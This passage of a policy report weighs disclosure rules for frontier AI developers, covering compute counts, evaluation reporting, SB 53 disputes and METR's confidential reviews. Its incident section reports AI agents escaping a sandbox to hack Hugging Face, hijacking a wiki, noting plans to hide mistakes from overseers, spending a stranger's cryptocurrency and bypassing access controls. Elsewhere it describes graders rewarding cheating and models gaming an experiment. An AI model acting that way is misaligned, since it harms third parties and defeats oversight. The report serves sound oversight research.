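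Casper and colleagues would count everything the developer spends, with two exceptions. The first is for free resources from other people, such as a downloaded model. They suggest still counting anything the developer itself released in, for example, the previous six months, so that it can't publish a half-finished model and then build on it without counting the earlier work. The second is for work done only to reduce risks to society, so that the rule doesn't discourage safety work. This exception seems less useful because much safety training also makes a model more pleasant to use, so developers and auditors would argue over what qualifies.

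They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute. A developer that pays people to write its training data spends a lot of money but uses no compute, while one that generates the data with a model does the reverse. With two thresholds, a developer can't escape the law just by switching between these methods.

European rules already close part of the gap. The EU compute count includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. For a model distilled from a larger one, the count also includes the larger model's compute, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). This can be hard to apply when another company owns the larger model and keeps its compute secret. In such cases, Casper and colleagues would accept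 a reasonable estimate based on the price the developer paid.

An overseer can catch false totals with the same formula that helps rivals. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the American threshold, but its files list 10^12 active parameters and 3 × 10^13 tokens. Pre-training alone must have taken about 6 × 10^12 × 3 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^26 operations, twice the declared total. Chip records provide another check, so the developer would have to falsify several sets of records consistently to hide the difference.

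These checks work only if the overseer knows about the training run. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the European Commission, examines how hard it is to verify both declared and undeclared runs. With an undeclared run, there are no reported figures to check, so the overseer would have to look for chips or electricity that the developer can't account for.

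Casper and colleagues want developers to submit an itemised account with a reason for each estimate and exemption. This account should go only to the overseer, because the breakdown would let a rival separate pre-training from everything else and apply the formula again. The public can see the total as a range.

### Data, methods and copying without disclosure

The amount of training data is of little use by itself for judging safety, since a model can learn dangerous biology from a very small part of the data. An overseer mainly needs the figure to check the compute total. Rivals can use it to work out the balance between data and network size, so there is little reason to publish anything more precise than a broad range.

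Current descriptions of data sources, by contrast, reveal very little. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, a model report, lists information from the public internet, from partners, and from users, trainers and researchers. A rival learns practically nothing from this list, and an overseer can't tell whether OpenAI removed material on, say, making viruses more infectious. Naming the dangerous topics a developer filtered out would help overseers a lot and competitors very little. Disclosing the proportions of each source and the quality filters would help competitors more, because these details resemble the recipes that Pennsylvania's drillers learned from each other.

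Competitors can also copy a model's abilities without any disclosure, through distillation. They send many questions to the stronger model, collect its answers, and train their own model to give similar ones. They don't need to know the original's size, data or training method, because the answers contain much of what it learned. If customers can buy access to a model, so can a competitor, directly or through someone else.

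Distillation weakens but doesn't remove the case for secrecy about released models. A competitor that trains on a model's answers gains some of the model's ability without learning how the developer produced it, so it can't easily use the developer's method to build something better. Distillation also requires access to those answers, which competitors normally don't have if the developer uses the model only internally. A report on internal deployment may therefore reveal something that distillation can't.

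### How long a lead lasts

By Raschka's calculation, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind closed models on 3 December 2026. Such a short lag suggests that secrecy does not protect developers well. Raschka took the model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found the first publicly available closed model to match it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

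The measured lag depends on the end date used. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew each day after that because no better open-weight model appeared. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had already been selling access to the model since 23 October. Measured to that date, the lag was 52 days.

The measured lag of open models also depends on the tests. On another Artificial Analysis index, Kimi beat Fable 5.1 and trailed only one model. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers may have trained on public test questions or similar material, so the private figure is probably closer to the real gap at the time.

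Even so, all these estimates are under a year, which suggests that an 18-month delay, like the one for patent applications, would protect most capability secrets for longer than necessary. But the lag doesn't measure the value of secrecy. Open-weight developers may be behind because they have fewer chips or because closed developers can learn from user feedback, which Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) mentions as a possible advantage. Open-weight developers may also be catching up through distillation, without discovering the secret methods. If closed developers had published those methods, the lag might have been three weeks or still three months. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lead is longer.

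### Trying to rediscover a training method

An Epoch AI experiment from October 2026 comes closer to measuring the value of one secret method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked two AI models to improve on a strong existing post-training method. Human researchers had recently found a better one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen it, and each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

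Neither model came close to matching the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of its gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch AI allowed for the model's slower training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither write-up made this clear.

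Epoch AI also tested newer models whose training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. Neither model fully solved the task.

The experiment suggests that keeping a training method secret can protect a developer, at least against a competitor that relies on AI models with a small budget. It also suggests that publishing a method doesn't immediately give a competitor the full benefit, since someone still has to make it work. Both conclusions are tentative, because the test covered one method and a few models, and a rival company has experienced researchers, far more chips and probably some rumours about what the developer is doing. AI is also improving quickly, so the protection may not last.

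Neither the open-weight lag nor this experiment shows how much a competitor would gain from the kind of summary a disclosure law requires. To measure that, an overseer could modify the experiment, giving one group of AI agents no information about a new method, another group the proposed public summary, and a third the full description. If the group with the summary did no better than the group with nothing, the summary would probably be safe to publish. The original experiment used only thousands of dollars' worth of computing per model, so an overseer could afford to repeat it for important disclosures. The overseer would need models that hadn't already learned the method, and several runs per group to rule out luck.

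### Computing for internal use

The split of a developer's computing between internal and public use is the hardest of these figures to handle. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report how much of their internal inference (the running of trained models) goes to models doing sensitive work such as AI research, averaged over the month before publication. Giving a model more computing when it runs can raise its ability far beyond what its training compute suggests, so an overseer could use the figure to judge how powerful internal systems are. A shift of computing towards internal use can also be an early sign that a developer is automating its research.

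Competitors would be interested for the same reasons. Outsiders track the supply of chips, so a disclosed percentage can help them work out how many chips a developer is using internally. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, for example, reports that Broadcom's shipments of one family of AI chips reached the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If rivals knew that a developer had a million chips and that its internal share rose from 20% to 50%, they would know that it had moved 300,000 chips to internal use.

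Charnock and colleagues also worry that if a company publishes a sharp rise in the computing it devotes to AI research, its competitors may feel they have to do the same and spend less time on safety as a result. They think the overall risk is minimal, but still recommend confidential reporting for figures that might intensify a race between companies. Where publication is possible, they suggest normalised figures or broad summaries. A normalised series might set the first quarter at 100 and report later quarters relative to it. This would hide the amounts but still show the acceleration that would alarm a competitor.

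Some developers already publish similar information. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, and that researchers at the 90th percentile use more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day. A required report would therefore surprise OpenAI's competitors less. Secrecy could also intensify a race if companies that can't see each other's plans assume the worst.

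Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Since a mistake could be hard to reverse, it makes sense to send current figures to the overseer and publish only broad ranges several months later. A competitor has less reason to rush in response to an old figure, though a steep rise would still worry it. The overseer could also report industry-wide trends, such as whether internal use is growing faster than public use.

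## Document studies of what published AI safety reports tell a reader

Researchers have begun to score AI developers' published reports by how much a reader can learn from them. The results show which facts companies withhold, and which facts one company publishes while its closest rivals keep them secret. This comparison between rivals is a rough test of whether the secrecy is necessary.

### What the transparency index measures

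The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Wan and colleagues published in December 2025, scores companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four concern what went into a company's main model, including 12 on how the company acquired its data and nine on computing. The other 66 concern the model itself and what happens after release.

The index team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 wrote their own transparency reports. The team compiled reports on the other six, using AI agents to search for information and checking the results by hand.

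| Companies (individual scores where reported) | Average score in 2025 | Reported changes since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM (95), Writer, AI21 Labs (66) | 78 | |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 | Amazon −2, Anthropic −5, Google −6, OpenAI −14, Meta −29 |
| Mistral, Midjourney (14), xAI (14) | 15 | Mistral −37 |

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The rise followed a change of method. The team relied on public information in 2023, but in 2024 it asked companies to submit reports, and they released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Asking companies specific questions can evidently get them to disclose a lot even without a legal duty, but the effect didn't last. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, and last and second to last in 2025.

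A company's total score is a poor guide to its safety reporting because a figure for energy use counts as much as a safety test. The individual indicators are more useful. Anthropic discloses everything that OpenAI does except its policy on keeping and deleting data and its payments to outsiders who find flaws, and it also discloses items that OpenAI does not. If OpenAI claimed that one of those additional items was a trade secret, an overseer could reasonably ask why a direct competitor publishes it.

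Companies are most secretive about training data, training compute, how people use their models and what effects the models have. The threshold model predicts secrecy about data and compute, since rivals can use both. But according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earn about five times as many points for these and other inputs as the others. These companies may disclose more because their customers insist on answers or because they have fewer secrets worth keeping, but the scores don't show which.

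At the other extreme, xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks (Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*). Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Claude 4 and o3 among the models the index covers, and both have since had several successors. The index also predates California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It is now mainly useful as a baseline for judging whether the law improves transparency.

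### What a reader needs in order to interpret a test

A company can earn points for reporting a test that readers still can't interpret. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting one kind of test, fixed sets of questions about chemical and biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, and most of them serve to answer five questions:

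- **Threat.** Which dangerous ability does the test measure, and how could someone misuse it?
- **Content.** How many questions are there, of what type, and how does the developer mark the answers? What does a typical question look like?
- **Effort.** How hard did the testers push the model? The answer depends on the exact version, the prompts and tools, and whether safeguards were on. A model that refuses to answer gets a low score even if it knows the answers.
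- **Human baseline.** How well do experts do on the same questions?
- **Pass mark.** What result would have led the developer to a different conclusion?

The standard also asks for the uncertainty in each score and for any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 relevant criteria for its best-documented test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19.

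The omissions affect what readers conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of those comparisons is unfair to the humans, who took a harder version of the test.

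OpenAI's report gave o3 and an older model, o1, the same score, 59%, on a virology troubleshooting test in which the model had to pick one correct answer. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have thought the newer model was no better at virology.

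Reed and colleagues assessed the reports against a standard they had helped to write. Two of them scored most tests independently, all three settled disagreements together, and they let the companies comment. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, and their impression is that reporting has improved over the years.

Sixteen of the 23 criteria compared across the reports were at least partly met by one or more companies. A law could require those items with little risk, since at least one leading developer has already published each of them. No report gave a sample question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's best performance, or concrete conditions under which the developer would have changed its conclusion. Those conditions are the easiest of the three to require, because publishing a pass mark doesn't reveal the developer's methods. Developers may object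 that they weigh many results together, but Reed and colleagues answer that a company can publish an indicative set of results in advance and still revise its interpretation later.

### One finding from a 2026 report, phrase by phrase

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" rating for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety framework calls for extra safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI concluded that this model didn't need them because it lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to work by itself for extended periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes the company's summary of its finding, which supports only limited conclusions by itself:

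| Phrase | What an outsider can conclude | What the phrase leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "did not demonstrate" | The tests did not reveal the ability | Whether the model lacks it or the testers failed to bring it out |
| "long-range autonomy capabilities" | OpenAI considered whether the model can work alone for long periods | How many hours count as long, and on what kind of task |
| "based on proxy evaluations" | OpenAI measured something related to the ability | How often such a test misses the ability itself |
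| "confirmed by internal expert judgments" | OpenAI's own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, supported the finding | What evidence they saw, and whether anyone disagreed |

The proxy matters most. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and is working on better tests. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability. The proxy test detects it in 70% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. After a reassuring result, the reader should put the chance at:

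(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 25%

If the test detected the ability in 95% of such models, the chance would fall to about 5%.

A reader's conclusion also depends on how likely they thought the ability was before seeing the test result. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, objected that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. A reader who therefore starts with an 80% estimate that the new model has the ability would still be at 57% after the same negative result from the test that detects it 70% of the time. OpenAI could help by publishing an estimate of how often its proxy misses the ability, perhaps from trying it on models already known to work alone for long periods, and this would tell rivals and attackers very little.

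### Why developers hold back the questions

Developers have good reason to keep test questions secret. Published questions spread online, where developers collect training data, so their next models may memorise the answers and score higher than their ability warrants. A model that can answer half of all questions in a field should score 50 on a fresh test of 100 questions. If it has memorised the answers to 20 of them, it gets those right along with half of the other 80, and scores 60.

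Leaked questions inflate a model's score on a test of weapons knowledge, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. This is a safer mistake than the one they cause on a test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests, where they make it look safer than it is. A developer that knows the weapons questions could also train a model to fail them, so a low score would be weak evidence that the model lacks this knowledge.

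Outsiders can't easily tell whether test questions leaked into a model's training data. Shen and colleagues cite research in which models reproduced word for word passages that were not in their training data, so a model that reproduces a test question hasn't necessarily been trained on it. No company in the transparency index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

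Test questions about dangerous science can also inform attackers. A question about why a laboratory procedure fails reveals the difficult step, and the marking guide explains how to get past it. The prompts that testers used to bring out a model's full ability might help someone else do the same, and Reed and colleagues note that such details may also be commercially valuable.

Publishing one sample question reveals much less than publishing the whole test, and it can be very informative. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions for Claude Opus 4 as testing knowledge of biological weapons and the steps of weaponisation. Readers can't tell from this description whether the model had to recall facts or plan. A single example would help, and Anthropic could leave that question out of future scores. It could also black out sensitive words, such as the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI did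 in a 2024 study.

Summary statistics carry even less risk. If a model answers 20 of 33 questions correctly, its score is 61%, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. A rise to 70% in the next model could easily be due to chance. Readers can work this out only if they know the number of questions.

An overseer can also publish half of a test and keep the other half private. If the two halves are equally hard and a model does much better on the published one, it was probably trained on those questions. When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

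These remedies improve how developers report a test, but they can't make the test more rigorous. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for evaluation results, warns that developers may treat a complete report as proof of a rigorous evaluation. An independent body should therefore give an opinion on the test itself and confirm that the developer described it accurately.

### Missing assessments in the first filings under SB 53

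SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, so outsiders can compare the framework's commitments with the developer's reports. The Midas Project made this comparison for OpenAI and alleges at least three violations in 2026.

The earliest allegation concerns the missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that the report released with the model clarified it. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model has long-range autonomy as well as high cyber risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Even if OpenAI's interpretation is right, the company explained the rule in the same report where it declared that the model had passed. A law could require developers to publish such clarifications before they apply them.

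The later allegations concern OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet the law's requirements. The framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three tiers for every category, with precautions for each tier. But its reports on the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contain no tiers, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

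OpenAI did assess these models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. The company says it is "confident" that it complies with SB 53, and that the new framework explains how its existing practices fit the law. This is a partial answer for cyber risk, but it doesn't explain why there was no loss-of-control assessment. The Midas Project says the older framework doesn't include one.

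The allegations remain unproven. California's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, but the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an investigation of incidents involving the company's models, not of missing risk tiers.

There is little public evidence so far about what developers have redacted under SB 53 or how they have justified it. The disputes with OpenAI are about assessments it left out altogether. Readers can see a redaction, and the law requires the developer to justify it, but they normally can't tell when something has been omitted. The Midas Project could spot this omission because OpenAI had promised the tiers in its own framework.

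That gives developers a reason to promise less next time. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring the same headings in every model report. A developer that had not tested for loss of control would then have to write "not assessed" under that heading, which would inform the public without helping rivals or attackers much.

### OpenAI's published cases of agent misbehaviour

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, didn't cover the hack, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers that gap a mistake (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In September outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI then said it was "past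 time" to set standards for sharing such incidents (Gizmodo, *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*).

It published a voluntary reporting framework that month, with six cases, which Forlini (2026) describes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. By 16 October its disclosure page had 19 cases. Some are quite detailed:

- During a training run for a version of Astra, the model left notes telling itself not to be subservient to people. This happened 27 times.
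- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol left itself notes about hiding mistakes from its human overseer.
- A model that needed a web citation uploaded a file of its own so that it could cite it.
- A model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to finish a test task.
- An internal model got around access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data.

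In the hospital case, OpenAI reported that the AI model grading the task did not consistently flag the behaviour. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had already suggested that automated graders might have rewarded cheating in earlier training and so contributed to the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI's account of causes gives researchers some evidence on that idea and other developers a reason to check their own graders. OpenAI could publish it without naming the website.

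Readers learn much less from the cases about how common misbehaviour is. An OpenAI researcher called the 27 notes relatively infrequent, but a reader needs the total number of training episodes to judge that. The rate would be 2.7% if there were 1,000 episodes and about one in 370,000 if there were 10 million.

OpenAI also decides which cases to publish. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity by 26 September. One case can affect many organisations, so this number doesn't prove that OpenAI is hiding cases. But Parekh's *AI* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Nineteen chosen examples can't represent that many episodes, so an overseer would need counts by type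 and a random sample of the logs.

Timing is the most worrying part of the record. All four cases that OpenAI added in mid-October happened in June, and OpenAI didn't learn about three of them until August or September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). European reporting deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of an incident (The Next Web, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*), so a short deadline would probably have brought these reports forward, but OpenAI still couldn't have reported those three before August. Incident reports should give both the date of the event and the date of discovery, because the gap between them is a useful measure of how well a developer monitors its own agents.

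The Next Web adds that misbehaviour without a security breach or measurable harm doesn't fit neatly into any of the European incident categories. Astra's notes to itself are probably an example. An overseer would still want early warnings like these, and a regular summary with totals would be a better way to collect them than an emergency notice for each one.

### Data summaries that miss their aims

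Published summaries of training data have a different weakness. A developer can fill in every required field truthfully and still not give readers what the law was supposed to provide. Shen and colleagues call the belief that such summaries achieve their aims a fallacy, and name the problem the specification gap. They distinguish descriptions of the data from actual access to it, which can mean a yes-or-no answer about a single item, a sample, or the full dataset. Laws such as California's AB 2013 mainly require descriptions:

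| Aim | Minimum disclosure needed | Is a description enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Learn whether the data include personal information | Description | Yes |
| Find out whether the data include one's own name | Yes or no for that item | No |
| Check whether the developer used a particular copyrighted work | Yes or no for that work | No |
| Check whether test questions leaked into the data | Yes or no for each question | No |
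| Judge whether the data represent the population | Large random sample or full dataset | No |

This qualifies Hattingh's argument that data summaries can help outsiders judge whether test questions leaked into the training data. A developer can describe how it tried to remove them, but readers have to trust that it succeeded.

Companies may also make inaccurate disclosures even when the law requires them to report. Shen and colleagues call this problem the enforcement gap and illustrate it with American food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

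AB 2013 may be even harder to enforce. It names no enforcement agency, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation under California's general law on unfair competition. An honest summary of its training data can cost a company far more, since it may give copyright owners grounds to sue. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright suit for $1.5 billion. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their summaries vague.

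The remaining fallacy is expecting accurate disclosure alone to change what developers do or what the public understands. The fracking studies suggest that disclosure sometimes changes conduct, but the improvement was larger where newspapers and local groups used the information. Few people can use a list of data sources in this way.

An overseer would learn more about safety by asking specific questions about the training data than by reading a longer public summary. For example, it could ask whether the data contain particular documents on making viruses more infectious, and compare the answers with the developer's description of its filters. Checking for leaked test questions this way is harder, because asking the developer about private test questions reveals them. The overseer needs a way to search the data without showing the developer what it is looking for.

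## Case studies of confidential access and of proof without revealing data

An overseer can sometimes check a fact that must stay confidential. Usually, a developer lets an outsider read internal documents under an agreement about what the outsider may say afterwards. Technical methods can also let the outsider confirm a claim without seeing the data behind it.

### What METR learned from Anthropic's private files

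Outside testing often leaves evaluators unsure of a model's abilities. Before Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. A small amount of extra information from Anthropic supported METR's view that the model was roughly on trend.

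Access also helps an evaluator judge the reasoning behind a published conclusion. METR (2026) used non-public material to review Anthropic's February claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, and Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, and would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. A regulator that recorded only whether the reviewer agreed would have missed most of these details.

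Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment among other dangers. Its argument about misalignment rests mainly on three claims: the models probably lack strong covert abilities, severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and safeguards would probably stop most attempts at serious harm. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

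Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is weaker reassurance than "low" suggests, because limited capability is the reason most likely to stop applying with the next model.

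The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review reports this without revealing what the examples were. A law could require every confidential review to state plainly whether the withheld evidence made the reviewer more or less worried, which would tell the public a lot while giving attackers very little information.

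The public and private versions of the August report also differ on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. The public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since the speed-up can't be measured to within 0.03. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning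 threshold.

In both parts, the private evidence was less reassuring than the published text. Milgrom's model of selective reporting predicts this, though two examples from one company can't show how large the difference usually is. Anthropic does disclose some embarrassing facts. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the public version, points out that the company admits to a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters for chemical and biological dangers.

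METR could make these comparisons because it had both the redacted and the unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Officials in California, New York and Illinois normally get only the redacted text, so they can't check whether a company's public version is fair.

### One assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs by itself without any human's knowledge or permission.

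Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could release, and METR wrote the public report.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says this conclusion needed fewer caveats than earlier ones because of the depth of access. The assessment covered companies over a set period instead of single models at release, so it included models that the public had never used. A law on internal deployment could copy that arrangement.

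The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR showed them a draft a week before publication and made small corrections. But until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave the exercise without METR telling anyone, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined the four participants and then withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise their own information, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant.

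The terms differed in METR's later work with Anthropic:

| Assessment | What METR could examine | What a company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies, February–March | Best internal models; non-public facts on their use and monitoring | Redact its own facts; leave silently; no approval of the final text | Companies removed some supporting detail |
| Anthropic on misalignment, October | The internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions |
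| Anthropic on research speed, November | The private risk report and extensive other data | Redact non-public facts; METR could say so | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

The third row comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable worry given what Pennsylvania's drillers learned from each other. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about ambiguous evidence they cannot see.

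A few weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR but was expressing personal views, had argued against this kind of dependence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, because the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone's verdict to be decisive. She argues that developers mostly learn about each other's safety practices from public documents, since sharing them privately is legally and socially difficult, and that scientists outside the companies would make different trade-offs between safety and speed. Publishing the evidence would also let other people distinguish competent evaluators from those who are just friendly to developers.

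These are strong arguments for publishing evidence about safeguards and incidents once the developer has fixed any weakness. They are less persuasive for evidence about what makes research faster, because the reader who benefits most may be a rival. A second evaluator could instead read the same files separately and publish its own estimate. Outsiders would then know whether two sets of experts drew the same conclusion, without seeing the evidence themselves.

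### Evaluators who need to be invited back

METR is unusually frank about how its dependence on good relationships with the developers affected the four-company report. It says this influenced both its offer of a silent exit and its reluctance to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and the omissions may well have been minor, but readers can't check that.

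In October 2026 Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members received company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analyses. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need to be independent, which means they hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

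Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time.

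METR's reviews partly answer the charge that evaluators are too friendly with the companies they review, since a captured evaluator is unlikely to have written the October review. The objection about power is harder to answer, because METR lacks the legal protection that lets bank examiners work among a bank's employees and still criticise the bank. The proposal in Congress to place government evaluators inside AI companies would fix this. A smaller step would be to let developers choose among approved evaluators but require them to tell the regulator why whenever they end or restrict an evaluator's access.

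Hackers target confidential evaluators as well as regulators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that works on the developer's own computers has less sensitive data for attackers to steal, though the developer may be able to see what the evaluator examines.

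### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators need more than documents. Charnock and colleagues note that for METR's work on Anthropic's sabotage report, Anthropic supplied existing internal documents and answered METR's questions in writing and in conversation. Such conversations are useful only if staff feel free to answer.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

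The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR took place, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

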